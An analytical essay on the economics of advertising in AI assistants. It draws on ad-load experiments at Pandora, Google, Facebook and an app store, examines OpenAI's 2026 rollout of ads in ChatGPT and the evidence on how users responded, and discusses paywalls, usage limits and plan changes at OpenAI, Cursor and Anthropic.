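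That method gives no answer until the test is over, so the engineers added a second comparison. Each day they gave the heavier ad load to a new set of users who normally saw fewer ads, for that day only. These newcomers and the long-exposed group saw the same pages on the same day, so any difference in how often they clicked came from what the long-exposed group had learned so far.

Blindness adds a term to the break-even rule. If users become less responsive to each ad by a fraction b, the extra ads pay only while

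(1 + g)(1 − L)(1 − b) > 1.

If showing more ads raises a company's ad revenue by 20% in the first week, a later 17% drop in how often people click on each ad will erase that gain, even if no users leave.

Google found that ads had strong long-term effects on smartphone users, and it cut the number of ads in its mobile search results by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business, but they worked on Google's search ads and gave no revenue figures. It is a rare example of a company showing fewer ads because of how users behaved, without users having to complain or leave.

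A company can also respond to ad blindness by improving its ads. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, found that the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked before affected their willingness to click. Good ads made people more willing to look at the next one. In 2011, Google changed the auction that decides which ads appear so that it accounted for these lasting effects.

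How quickly ad blindness hurts a company depends on how it charges advertisers. If they pay per click, revenue falls as soon as people stop clicking. If they pay per view, the company keeps earning until advertisers realize their ads no longer work and offer less for them.

### Ads that users don't mind

The break-even rule assumes that ads drive people away, but some ads may do the opposite. *What People Really Think About Search Engine Ads. (You Might Be Surprised.)* (Kinni, 2024) describes a two-month experiment in 2017 at a widely used American search engine. Half the users saw the usual ads. For the other half, the company moved 17% of the ads in the main column of results to the side of the page, where people were less likely to notice them.

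In *Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages?*, Sahni and Zhang (2020) reported from data on 3.3 million people that users who saw the usual ads made 2.5% more searches than those who saw fewer. They estimate that the usual ads also earned the company 4.3% to 14.6% more. A company in this position gains both users and revenue from the ads.

The app store's users also searched more when they saw more ads, but they searched on fewer days, and the increase was a bad sign. Sahni and Zhang have better grounds for interpreting their increase favorably, because their users came back to the search engine for more separate sessions. The effect also lasted after their experiment ended, and it was larger among people who had previously searched for a rival search engine and could presumably have left most easily.

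The likely explanation is that ads helped people find websites that were hard to find in the ordinary search results. A new site ranks low even if it is good, because few links point to it, but an ad can put it near the top straight away. The newest tenth of websites got 10% more traffic under the usual ads. But the experiment compared an average of about one ad in the main column with slightly fewer, so it doesn't show how people would react to five. It also covered only lighter users, because a coding error had spoiled the random assignment of frequent users.

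Facebook has run the longest test of whether ads make a product worth less to its users. Since 2013 it has kept a random group of users, 0.5% of the total in 2022, almost entirely ad-free from the day they join. For *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (2024), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues surveyed 53,166 people across 13 countries, drawn from this group and ordinary users. They offered each person a sum between $5 and $100 to give up Facebook for a month, and a random 2% of the offers were real.

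The typical user with ads wanted $31.04 to give up Facebook, and the typical user without ads wanted $31.95. The gap could be due to chance, though the survey was probably large enough to detect a 10% difference. Users with ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook, but that may be because they clicked on ads and left the site.

These figures probably understate the harm of ads somewhat. The survey included only people who still used Facebook, so it missed anyone the ads had driven away. The comparison also covers only the ad load that Facebook had chosen, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn against applying it to much heavier ones. Four of the seven researchers worked for Facebook's owner, Meta, when they published the paper, and a fifth had worked there during the research.

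People may even prefer ads for things they want. In a second part of the browser-extension experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues replaced users' Facebook ads with the same number of ads meant for other people. Users clicked on far fewer ads and in the long run spent 13% less time on Facebook, a larger change than hiding most of the ads had produced.

Ads can be profitable even when they reduce purchases. In *Does Sponsored Search Advertising Augment Organic Search?*, Moshary (2025) studied an online marketplace that removed all search ads for 3% of its visitors. Those visitors bought more, so the ads were reducing the marketplace's sales and commissions. But it earned more from advertisers than it lost in commissions. An assistant company that earns commissions would also have a reason to avoid ads that discourage purchases, but this evidence suggests that the lost commissions may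 not be enough to deter it.

### Putting ads where users object least

A company can show more ads to some users than to others, and in the app store, extra ads paid off only on some searches. Rashid and Yoganarasimhan took the 10,000 search phrases that led to the most installs from ads and ranked them by how often people installed the advertised app. In the bottom third, extra ads brought in no more money and still reduced total installs. In the top third, revenue rose steeply with each added ad.

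They then built a system that chooses the number of ads separately for each phrase. It takes the last three days of searches for that phrase and calculates, for each number of ads from one to six,

score = 0.01 × average revenue per search + average installs per search.

The system then shows whichever number of ads scores highest. In a hypothetical example from the paper, a search phrase scores 0.86 with two ads and 1.11 with six while a popular brand is advertising, so the system shows six. People install fewer apps per search with six ads than with two (0.27 versus 0.50), but the extra revenue outweighs the difference. A day later the brand has stopped advertising, the scores are 0.80 with two ads and 0.54 with six, and the system goes back to two.

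The store put 90% of its users on this system and measured the results over 22 days in December 2023. The system showed an average of about three ads per search but earned as much per user as always showing five. Its users also installed 3% more apps than people who always saw five ads. Better placement recovered most of the installs lost to heavy advertising.

How well users fare under such a system depends on how many installs the company will give up for a given amount of revenue, which is set here by the number 0.01. A larger number would make the same system show more ads. Rashid and Yoganarasimhan took 0.01 from the trade-off they saw in the first experiment, and they stress that it isn't a judgement about users' long-run welfare.

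The app store chose not to adjust ads to the individual because of privacy and fairness concerns, but other companies do. On Facebook, fixed differences between users account for about two-thirds of the daily variation in ad load, and Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues argue that the most profitable policy is to show more ads to people who mind them less. Goli, Reiley and Zhang found that Pandora could increase its subscription profit without reducing its advertising profit by redistributing ads among its listeners, though this might leave listeners worse off.

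Backlash from some users protects the others less when a company can set the number of ads for each user. A traditional radio station plays the same ads to all its listeners, so those who would switch off keep the number of ads down for those who wouldn't. Once a company can tell the two groups apart, it can show fewer ads to the first and more to the second.

### From music and search to assistants

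Search is the closest match to an assistant, because people arrive with a question and a relevant ad may help answer it. Pandora's ads interrupted the music, so an ad below an assistant's answer is probably less annoying, although an ad beside a question about debt or illness might be worse. The app store's ads pushed useful results down the page, which an assistant's ads don't do if they stay outside the answer.

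Companies that run assistants also have far more to gain from pushing people to subscribe, so ads could be worth showing partly because they annoy users. Suppose that a heavier ad load affected ChatGPT's free users exactly as one more ad per hour affected Pandora's listeners. Use would fall by about 2%, costing OpenAI about 2 cents of the 90 cents a year it earns from ads per free user. Another 0.14% of free users would subscribe, and at $240 a year for a Plus plan, they would bring in about 34 cents per free user before the cost of serving them. Fewer people would probably take a $20-a-month plan than a $5 one, but the share who subscribed would have to be about 17 times smaller before the lost ad revenue outweighed the new subscriptions.

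None of these experiments added ads to a product people were used to having without them. Pandora, the app store and the search engine already had ads, and Facebook's ad-free group had never seen many ads. If Kahneman and colleagues are right that people judge a change against the terms they are used to, the first ad in an assistant should cause more resentment than a fifth ad in an app store.

The experiments also attracted no angry articles, and most participants didn't know that other people were seeing more or fewer ads. If a change did make the news, users in every group would hear about it, and comparing the groups would miss most of the effect. Randomized tests therefore measure private annoyance well but not public anger, which appears only when a company openly changes the product for many people at once.

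## Advertising in ChatGPT and how users responded

In February 2026, OpenAI openly added ads to ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people were used to using without them. Their reaction is the best real test so far of whether backlash limits advertising in an AI assistant. OpenAI holds most of the data that would settle the question but has published very little of it, so the available evidence is mainly the company's own decisions, outsiders' counts of the ads and a few opinion surveys.

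### From "last resort" to launch

At Harvard University in May 2024, Altman said that he found the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" and thought of advertising as a "last resort" for OpenAI. By late 2025, the company was working on ads. On December 2, Altman declared an internal "code red" that paused all work on them, according to the trade site PPC Land. Google's Gemini was catching up, and Altman wanted staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT.

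Around the same time, users complained about app suggestions in ChatGPT that looked like advertising but were not. ChatGPT had started suggesting apps from companies such as Peloton and Target, sometimes in conversations that had nothing to do with exercise or shopping. Some paying subscribers posted screenshots of the suggestions. OpenAI said nobody had paid for them, but its chief research officer, Mark Chen, conceded that the company "fell short", and OpenAI turned them off.

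Complaints led OpenAI to withdraw the suggestions within days, but it lost no revenue by doing so because the suggestions earned none. The episode also shows that people react to what looks like an ad, whether or not anyone paid for it.

Six weeks later, on January 16, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test real ads. Two days earlier, Google had insisted that it had no current plans for ads in the Gemini app (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*). Some of the online reaction was hostile. A Reddit commenter quoted in The New Republic's *AI Is Going to Revolutionize Advertising in the Worst Imaginable Way* wrote, "RIP ChatGPT". OpenAI went ahead with the test on February 9, for logged-in adults in the United States on the Free and $8 Go plans. Only some of them saw ads at first, and OpenAI planned to include the rest over the following weeks, according to AdExchanger's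 *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were*.

### What users see and what OpenAI promises

The original ad format is a small box below ChatGPT's answer, labelled as sponsored. In an example from OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), someone asks for help planning a potluck dinner, and an ad for an enchilada kit appears below ChatGPT's tips, showing the kit's price and cooking time. OpenAI chooses the ad by comparing advertisers' submissions with the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads the user has responded to before. Users can dismiss an ad, ask why they got it, delete their advertising data and turn off personalization.

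OpenAI published principles with the launch, promising that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers would never see anyone's conversations, only totals such as views and clicks. It also said that during the test it would not show ads to people it knew or predicted to be under 18, or near sensitive topics such as health, mental health or politics.

Plus, Pro and business subscribers see no ads. Go subscribers see ads even though they pay, and Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day. According to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, OpenAI has said it will always offer a plan without ads, but it left open the possibility of extending them to other paid plans. Plus subscribers therefore have no guarantee that an ad-free plan will still cost $20.

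OpenAI has kept its basic principles for advertising but changed how it sells ads and tracks their results. At launch, advertisers paid $60 per thousand views and had to spend at least $200,000, PPC Land reports. By the end of August, most campaigns were priced per click or aimed at a result such as a purchase, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Advertisers could also put OpenAI's tracking code on their own websites to learn what people did after clicking. Per-click pricing gives OpenAI a stronger reason to make ads relevant, and also a reason to make them harder to ignore, because an ad earns nothing if nobody clicks it.

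In October, OpenAI made ads in ChatGPT more prominent. Its *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced a picture-based format that appears while ChatGPT is generating an image. OpenAI planned to start testing it later that month, according to Schoon's *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (2026). An ad in that position doesn't push anything useful down the page, and the user is only waiting. But it is much larger than a line of text under an answer, and the user has nothing else to look at.

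### How quickly the ads spread

OpenAI showed ads only in the United States for just over two months. It launched them in Canada, Australia and New Zealand in mid-April, according to The Keyword, and had added the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by August 11. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) then announced 31 more countries. By October 21, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* put the number of advertisers at about 20,000 in late August.

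Annualized ad revenue, which scales a recent period's revenue up to twelve months, also grew quickly. OpenAI claimed $100 million in March and announced $1 billion on August 31, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI's $1 billion ad run rate*. In early December, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the figure had been $2 billion before the holidays and reached $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Cyber Monday is one of the busiest shopping days of the year, so the higher figure may not last.

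| Date in 2026 | Countries with ads | Annualized ad revenue | Weekly ChatGPT users |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 9 | 1 | Just starting | "Hundreds of millions" |
| March 26 | 1 | $100 million | Not given |
| Mid-April | 4 | Not given | Not given |
| August 11 | 9 | Not given | Not given |
| August 31 | Over 40 | $1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| October 21 | 89 | Not given | 1.2 billion |
| After November 30 | Not given | $3 billion | Not given |

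Ad revenue is growing very fast, but together these figures suggest it will total somewhat less than $1 billion in 2026. According to The Daily Upside, OpenAI had told people in April to expect $2.5 billion.

At $3 billion a year, ads would earn about $2.70 for each of the roughly 1.1 billion weekly users who don't pay, three times as much as in August. That is well below the rough estimate of $8 a year for serving an average user. OpenAI added dozens of countries and tens of thousands of advertisers over the same months, and advertisers pay more before Christmas, so the increase doesn't mean that each person sees three times as many ads.

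### How often an ad appears

OpenAI doesn't publish its ad load. Outsiders estimate it by sending ChatGPT many questions and counting the ads it shows, and their results depend heavily on what they ask.

In March, WIRED reporters asked ChatGPT 500 questions, each in a new conversation, and got an ad about 20% of the time, according to a summary in LLMBase's *ChatGPT Ads Analysis* (2026). Travel questions produced the most ads. In June, Robinson's *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses* (2026) reported that the marketing platform Evertune had reviewed more than 400,000 responses and found ads in about 13% of them. Questions about games had the lowest rate, at 6.7%. SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* gives a rate of 25.94% for questions with a commercial purpose, compared with 29.45% for AI Mode, Google's conversational search.

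These numbers aren't comparable, so they don't show that ads became rarer in spring and then doubled. WIRED counted only the start of conversations, Evertune covered twelve broad categories, and SE Ranking picked questions that advertisers would want to appear under. The marketing firms also sell advice about AI to advertisers, so they benefit if ChatGPT's ads seem important. The best evidence of a trend comes from Seer Interactive, an agency that followed its own data over time. Its *Our Early View of ChatGPT Ads* reports that the share of responses with ads rose significantly within about two weeks in July, though this is a short period and the agency urges caution.

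At Evertune's rate, someone who asks ten questions a day sees about nine ads a week. That is few compared with the app store that showed up to six ads above the results of a single search. SE Ranking found only one ad slot per answer, so ChatGPT's ad load could rise a lot before it matched that of an ordinary search page.

SE Ranking also found that about one ad in seven had no connection to the question. In areas such as relationships, news and politics, more than half were off-topic. Facebook users who got ads meant for other people eventually spent 13% less time on the site, so poor matching may drive people away more than the number of ads does.

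The firm also found ads on 28.69% of healthcare questions, compared with 2.64% in Google's AI Mode. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's February statement that ads were not eligible to appear near health topics. OpenAI made that promise for the test period and may have relaxed it since. SE Ranking may also have counted questions about buying insurance or vitamins, which OpenAI might treat as shopping. Users who remembered the promise could still reasonably feel that OpenAI had broken it.

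### Who sees the ads

*The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads* (August 2026), by Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa, examines which users get ads. The researchers ran a sock-puppet audit, creating 91 fake accounts to represent people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial compositions and comparing the ads each account received. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that they used 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers.

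That comes to fewer than three ads per hundred conversations, far below the marketing firms' rates. The researchers may have asked about shopping less often, or collected much of their data while OpenAI was still showing few ads.

Accounts from poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to get ads. The odds of an ad fell by about 2% for every extra $1,000 of median household income. This compounds, so in a neighbourhood where the median income is $50,000 lower, the odds are about 2.7 times as high. If the richer account got an ad in 2% of conversations, the poorer one would get an ad in about 5%.

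Lurie and her colleagues can't say why. Advertisers may have targeted certain areas, OpenAI's system may have assigned a higher value to some audiences, or the simulated people may have had different kinds of conversations. The pattern held across racial groups, and the researchers found no significant link between race and ads, but they caution that their sample was too small to rule one out.

If real users show the same pattern, ads most affect the people who can least afford $20 a month to remove them. Users who dislike the ads and can afford to upgrade may do so, which gains OpenAI a subscriber. The rest have to put up with the ads, accept fewer messages or leave, and the rough figures above suggest that OpenAI saves money in the short run when they leave.

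The audit also supports OpenAI on the separation of ads from the text of answers, which was clear. So far, the ads look much like those elsewhere on the internet. They mostly promoted a company in general, not a particular product, and retailers and information businesses accounted for about 57% of them.

### What people say about ads

Many people surveyed about ads in AI assistants object to them. The research firm Forrester polled 409 adults on the subject. In a much smaller survey of 48 people, 64.6% found ads in an assistant's answers unacceptable.

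That percentage is less precise than it looks because it represents 31 of 48 people. Even if the 48 were a random sample of the whole population, the true share could be anywhere from about half to about three-quarters. Forrester's larger sample narrows the uncertainty to about five percentage points either way, if it represents the population it came from.

The wording also matters, because an ad in an answer suggests a paid recommendation, whereas ChatGPT's ads appear below the answer. People who reject ads in answers may tolerate ads below them. People who call something unacceptable also may not do anything about it.

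Angry comments online have a different problem as evidence, since they come only from people who chose to post. A Reddit thread shows that some users are furious, but not whether they are one in five or one in five thousand. It can also attract journalists, who make the anger more damaging to the company.

### What OpenAI says about behaviour

OpenAI's statements are much more positive. On March 26, the company reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and low ad dismissal rates. It gave no numbers and didn't explain how it measured trust.

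OpenAI issued that verdict 45 days after launch, when it was showing very few ads. At the launch price of $60 per thousand views, revenue of $100 million a year means about 4.6 million views a day. If advertisers were by then paying half as much, the figure would be about 9 million, which is still small for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Doolpa's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Ad Pilot Hits $100M Annualized Revenue in Six Weeks* (2026) reports that about 85% of Free and Go users were eligible for ads, but fewer than 20% saw one on any given day. Even if the people who saw ads had disliked them a lot, an average across all users would have changed little.

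A low dismissal rate is also weak evidence that users are content with the ads. Users have to notice an ad and bother to close it, and Google's engineers found that people learn to ignore ads. Users who hated the ads enough to upgrade or leave would no longer see any to dismiss.

By August 31, OpenAI had changed its wording to say that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience "have remained strong". This is a weaker claim than "no impact", because a measure can fall a little and remain strong, but the change may only reflect a different writer's choice of words.

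The growth in users is stronger evidence that ads did not drive people away in very large numbers. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in the figures TechSpot reported, passed 1 billion by the end of August and reached 1.2 billion in October, an increase of about 300 million.

The ads could still have driven away many users. If 45 million people, or 5% of the original 900 million, had left because of ads, OpenAI would have needed 345 million new users to reach 1.2 billion, and the published total would be the same. For most of that period, most users also lived in countries without ads, so ads couldn't have driven them away. OpenAI showed ads only in the United States until mid-April, and in no more than nine countries until late August.

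A weekly user count also doesn't show when someone goes from opening ChatGPT every day to opening it once a week. At Pandora, about two-fifths of the lost listening came from people who kept using the service but on fewer days, and a weekly count would have missed much of that decline.

Comparing similar people with and without ads would answer the question far better. OpenAI must have been able to do this, because it showed ads to only some eligible Americans at first and could have compared how often the two groups came back. It could also have checked whether growth in use slowed more after April in Canada, which got ads that month, than in a similar country that got them in August or later. OpenAI has published no such comparison.

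It was probably too early for even a careful comparison to measure the full effect. Pandora's listeners took 12 to 15 months to react fully to a change in the number of ads. By early December 2026, ChatGPT had shown ads to American users for ten months and to most European users for little more than three.

Some users may also have reacted by subscribing to avoid the ads, though OpenAI hasn't said how many of ChatGPT's 100 million subscribers did so. This reaction benefits the company because it turns resentful free users into paying customers.

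### Whether OpenAI is holding back

Expected backlash could also limit advertising, if a company shows fewer ads than it would like in order to avoid trouble. OpenAI's behaviour gives this some support. Digiday reports that the company has said publicly that its whole advertising effort depends on keeping people's trust in ChatGPT. Digiday's *OpenAI opens up ChatGPT ads manager to the U.S.* adds that OpenAI's advertising executives repeatedly told the press and potential customers that ads couldn't come at the expense of users, and that advertisers' returns came second. In May, the company was still selling only one format, a small icon with text, although advertisers would probably have paid for something bigger.

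Executives have an obvious reason to say such things. But OpenAI kept to one ad per answer even though it was making heavy losses and was on course to miss its own advertising forecast. It could have shown more ads if it had cared only about this year's revenue.

OpenAI may also have started small for other reasons. It had never run an advertising business and had to build the tools, hire the staff and persuade companies that the ads worked. An advertising consultant told Digiday that nobody yet knew how best to run ads in ChatGPT. Showing few ads also helped support a high price. At $60 per thousand views, OpenAI needs to show a user about 130 ads a year to earn $8, compared with about 560 at Google's average price. The revenue shortfall may simply mean too few advertisers wanted to buy.

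During the "code red" of December 2025, Altman stopped the advertising work because he feared that people would prefer a better assistant from Google. This is a better example of users' power, although ads weren't what he feared would drive them away. He was evidently worried enough to put revenue second, at least for six weeks.

Whether the rollout was slow is also debatable. OpenAI went from one country to 89 in just over eight months, and PPC Land was already describing the pace as "unusually compressed" in May. OpenAI has also loosened its limits. It began by showing ads to logged-in adults, but by May advertisers in the United States could also reach people who hadn't logged in, according to Digiday's *'Expand thoughtfully'*. OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*, explains that the company screens out children using information attached to their accounts, which logged-out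 visitors don't have. Alongside the small text box, there is now a larger ad format with images.

OpenAI seems to be adding advertising in steps and checking for problems before each one. In March, it said that "positive signals" justified the next phase of the pilot. Expected backlash probably affects the size of the steps, and it may have kept the early ads small and well labelled. But whenever users react mildly, OpenAI has a reason to go further, and by then users have got used to the previous step. Immediate complaints are the most likely to stop OpenAI, but the Pandora experiment suggests that most of the damage comes later.

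Ads would have to bring in far more than they do now to cover much of OpenAI's spending. Doolpa reports that OpenAI internally projects $25 billion in ad revenue in 2029, about eight times the pace it reached after Cyber Monday. To reach that, even if the number of free users doubled by then, each would have to bring in more than $11 a year, four times as much as now.

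## Paywalls, usage limits and changed plans

Someone who resents the ads in ChatGPT can pay to remove them. At the advertising rate OpenAI reached after Cyber Monday, one upgrade to Plus brings in as much revenue as the ads shown to about 89 free users. The number of people who upgrade depends largely on which features the company includes in each plan.

### How companies divide users among plans

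The table shows ChatGPT's main plans for individuals in late 2026. It draws on OpenAI's help pages, including the *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ*, and the US prices given earlier.

| Plan | Price per month | Ads | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free, ads turned off | $0 | No | Fewer messages a day; some tools, such as image generation, may be missing |
| Free | $0 | Yes | Unlimited everyday text chats with a small model; limits on files, images, voice and other tools |
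| Go | $8 | Yes | The same small model, with higher limits on files, images and data analysis |
| Plus | $20 | No | Larger models and higher limits |
| Pro | $200 | No | The most powerful models and the highest limits |

OpenAI began giving Free and Go users unlimited text chats in the week of August 10, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026). It launched ads in the United Kingdom and several other countries that same week. A message cap saves computing, but it also limits how many ads people see, so a company has less reason to keep one once it earns money from conversations.

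In engagement-linked plans, the price, limits or rewards depend on how much a person uses the assistant. A coding tool may give subscribers monthly credits, which difficult tasks use up faster. People reach these limits while they are in the middle of something. A ChatGPT user who has made the day's last free image gets a notice with a button for buying Plus. The company makes its offer when the user most wants to continue and an interruption is most annoying.

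Economists call products that a company deliberately makes worse "damaged goods". Raymond Deneckere and Preston McAfee's 1996 paper of that name describes a cheaper IBM laser printer that was essentially the company's more expensive model with parts added to slow it from ten pages a minute to five. IBM could sell it to people who wouldn't pay full price without giving its business customers a discount.

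Suppose 30 professionals would pay $30 a month for an assistant and 70 casual users would pay $6. If the company sells only one version, it does best by charging $30, which earns it $900 and shuts out the casual users. Now it adds a weakened version for $5, which casual users will buy and professionals value at $8. To stop the professionals from trading down, the company has to cut the price of the full version to $27. It then earns $810 from the professionals and $350 from the casual users, or $1,160 in total. The professionals pay less than before, and the casual users get an assistant they want.

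So a weakened version doesn't have to leave anyone worse off, which was Deneckere and McAfee's most surprising result. But the company could charge professionals more if it made the cheap version even worse, as long as casual users kept buying it. Unlike the weakened printer, a smaller model costs less to run than the full version. Ads are closer to deliberate damage, although they also bring in revenue.

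Making the free version too frustrating can backfire. *Personalized Game Design for Improved User Retention and Monetization in Freemium Games* (Ascarza, Netzer and Runge, 2023) studied a free puzzle game with restrictions much like an assistant's. Players had five lives and regained one every half hour. From level 40, they had to wait five days or pay about $1 after every 20 levels. They could also buy extras that made a puzzle easier. The company ran a 12-week experiment on more than 300,000 players, giving easier puzzles to some of those who seemed likely to quit.

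As expected, players bought less during the easier rounds. But they played more and stayed longer, and their total spending rose, even on the first day. Some of the extra money came from people paying to skip the five-day wait. Frustrated players had been leaving quietly, so the company had a financial reason to relax one restriction. It kept the others and earned more from them.

### Paying to avoid ads

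The comparison with Pandora suggested that a company can profit from annoying its free users even if only a few of them upgrade. In *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) model this trade-off as a choice the company makes for each query. It can insert an ad in the answer or leave it out in the hope of winning a subscriber later. In the model, these choices affect how much people use the product and whether they stay.

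Upgrading may also reduce the pressure on a company to improve its free plan. People who most dislike the ads and can afford to upgrade stop seeing them, so they have less reason to complain. Those who stay on the free plan either mind the ads less or have less money. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) found in *Competition in Generative AI* that, in US card data through April 2026, people earning over $200,000 were 1.7 times as likely to pay for an AI service as those earning under $50,000. The audit of ChatGPT's ads suggests that people in poorer neighbourhoods also see more ads.

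Free users can also avoid ads without paying, by accepting lower message limits. When the feature launched, Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that Go subscribers could do this too, but OpenAI offered it only on the Free plan, and its help page still listed it only for that plan in October. To avoid ads, someone who pays $8 a month for Go must therefore either drop to the Free plan and accept the lower limits or pay another $12 a month for Plus. OpenAI warns that availability may vary by region and over time.

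Turning off ads became a worse deal in August. Before then, it lowered a user's existing message limit. Now it imposes a limit on ordinary text chats that users who see ads don't have. When ad-free users reach that limit, OpenAI may show them a banner offering a subscription or the option to turn ads back on.

In TechRadar's *I chose ChatGPT’s ad-free option so you don’t have to*, a reporter who tried the option expected an ad to be mildly irritating and running out of messages mid-conversation to be considerably worse. Many users would probably agree. If few people choose the ad-free option, the only reason may be that OpenAI limits its messages so tightly.

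Users could at first avoid ads by not signing in, according to Windows Report's *You Can Avoid ChatGPT Ads on the Free Plan*, but OpenAI now shows ads to logged-out visitors too. OpenAI has promised always to offer a free way to avoid ads, but it has not promised how many messages that option will include.

### Whether subscribers would accept ads

*Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (Rosendo-Rios and Shukla, 2026) reports four experiments, with 1,063 participants, on how people choose among such plans. In the first, Americans were asked to imagine that ChatGPT was introducing new plans. Some chose between a free plan with an older model and a $20 plan with the latest one. Others could also pick a free plan with the latest model and ads.

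| Plan | Share choosing it, two plans offered | Share choosing it, three plans offered |
|---|---|---|
| Free, older model | 66.3% | 18.2% |
| Free, latest model, with ads | Not offered | 70.2% |
| $20, latest model, no ads | 33.7% | 11.6% |

Even among people who already paid for an AI service, 18 of 33 (54.5%) chose the plan with ads. Because the sample is so small, the true share could be anywhere from about 38% to 70%.

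Taken literally, these choices would cut the company's monthly subscription revenue from $674 to $231 per 100 people. To make up the difference, each of the 70 people on the ad plan would have to bring in about $76 a year in advertising, roughly 28 times what a free ChatGPT user brings in now.

But nobody had to pay or watch an ad, and people were told to ignore any other constraints. A third of those offered two plans chose the $20 one, whereas Egan and colleagues find that only 2.9% of American consumers pay for a major AI service. The ad plan was popular, but it also came with a better model than the other free plan, so people may have chosen it despite disliking the ads. OpenAI's offer is less generous because it keeps its larger models for plans without ads.

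In the second experiment, Rosendo-Rios and Shukla added a $10 plan with fewer ads and asked people to rate all four plans. This time, the 45 paying subscribers clearly preferred the $20 plan, rating it 72 points on average, compared with 40 for each plan with ads. Free users rated the free plan with ads (55 points) about the same as the ordinary free plan (53), and rated the $10 plan lowest.

Rosendo-Rios and Shukla conclude that a second ad-supported plan stops subscribers from downgrading, because the harder choice makes them stick with what they have. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because they also changed other things. They switched from a single choice to ratings, and they made the free ad plan worse, with an ad after every search and no access to new features. Subscribers may have found that plan less attractive. A fairer test would have given some people three plans and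 others four, with everything else the same.

The other two experiments were about the ads themselves. In a mock version of ChatGPT, 208 British participants searched for clothing discounts and saw a text, picture or video ad. They found the three formats equally intrusive, but the "video" was a still image, so the test was weak.

In the last experiment, 228 people watched video ads they couldn't skip. When the ads came between a question and its answer, people rated the experience better with 30-second ads (2.46) than with six-second ads (2.16). Rosendo-Rios and Shukla therefore suggest that companies consider longer ads. But people gave the highest rating, 2.85, to short ads that played before or after all their searches, so keeping ads away from the answer seems to matter more than making them longer.

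OpenAI expected many subscribers to move to Go, a cheaper plan with ads. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI forecasts 80% drop in ChatGPT Plus as cheaper tier takes over* (2026), citing The Information, reports that the company projected Plus would shrink from 44 million subscribers in 2025 to 9 million in 2026, while Go would grow from 3 million to 112 million. Losing those Plus subscribers, at $240 a year each, would reduce OpenAI's revenue by $8.4 billion a year. The new Go subscribers would bring in $6.5 billion to $10.5 billion before ad revenue, depending on how many paid the US price rather than about $5 a month elsewhere.

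The forecast implied 121 million subscribers on these two plans, which was too optimistic. ChatGPT had only just passed 100 million subscribers in December, including business customers. Even so, OpenAI was planning for most of its paying customers to see ads.

### When companies change the terms

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, had one of the best-documented disputes. Until June 2025, its $20 Pro plan included 500 requests a month to outside models, and each request to Anthropic's Sonnet model counted as two. On June 16, the company replaced this with $20 worth of usage at the prices that model developers charge, so difficult requests used up the allowance faster. The same day, it introduced a $200 plan with 20 times as much usage as Pro, according to Willison in *Cursor*.

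Cursor had advertised "unlimited usage", but this applied only when customers let the editor choose the model. Some customers who chose a model themselves got unexpected bills. *The $20 AI trap Cursor didn't warn you about* (Gülen, 2025) reports that Michael Truell, the chief executive of Cursor's developer, Anysphere, apologized on July 4. In *Clarifying Our Pricing* (2025), Cursor offered to refund unexpected charges from the previous three weeks and promised advance notice of future changes, but it kept the new pricing.

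Subscribers to Anthropic's Claude already had a usage limit that reset every five hours, but some ran its programming tool, Claude Code, almost without stopping. On July 28, 2025, Anthropic announced weekly limits that would start a month later. It said the limits would affect fewer than 5% of subscribers, and that one person on a $200 plan had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Heavy users complained that they were losing what they had paid for. Anthropic introduced the limits on schedule and let subscribers to its more expensive Max plans buy extra usage.

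In early November 2026, OpenAI angered subscribers by merging the usage limits for ChatGPT and its programming agent, Codex. Programming could now use up what some subscribers had treated as two separate allowances. TechRadar's headline, *'Worst decision ever by OpenAI'*, reflects their anger. It's too early to know whether the complaints will make OpenAI change its mind.

Ads on the Go plan are a clearer case of a company changing what people had already bought. OpenAI said in January that it would soon test ads on Go in the United States, and its *Introducing ChatGPT Go* presented them as a way to make AI more accessible. But some people had subscribed before any ads reached them. The AI Downside's *‘I Just Feel Ripped Off’* (2026) quotes one of them, who wrote on Reddit in August that the ads had led them to try Claude, Gemini and Grok for the first time. OpenAI has since expanded ads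 to dozens more countries.

The same article quotes a Cursor customer whose annual plan with unlimited automatic mode was ending. It also quotes a developer who thought Google was slowing its older Gemini models to push people onto newer ones. The developer had seen response times rise from between 4 and 15 seconds to 50 or more, but was only guessing at the reason. These anecdotes, from a website devoted to the downsides of AI, can't show how common such experiences are, but they illustrate how easily customers suspect a company of deliberately making its product worse when they can't inspect it.

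No company in these cases withdrew its main change because of complaints. Reversals do happen, as when OpenAI brought back its GPT-4o model after users protested in 2025. But companies seem more willing to apologize for how they made a change than to give up the money or computing power it saves them.

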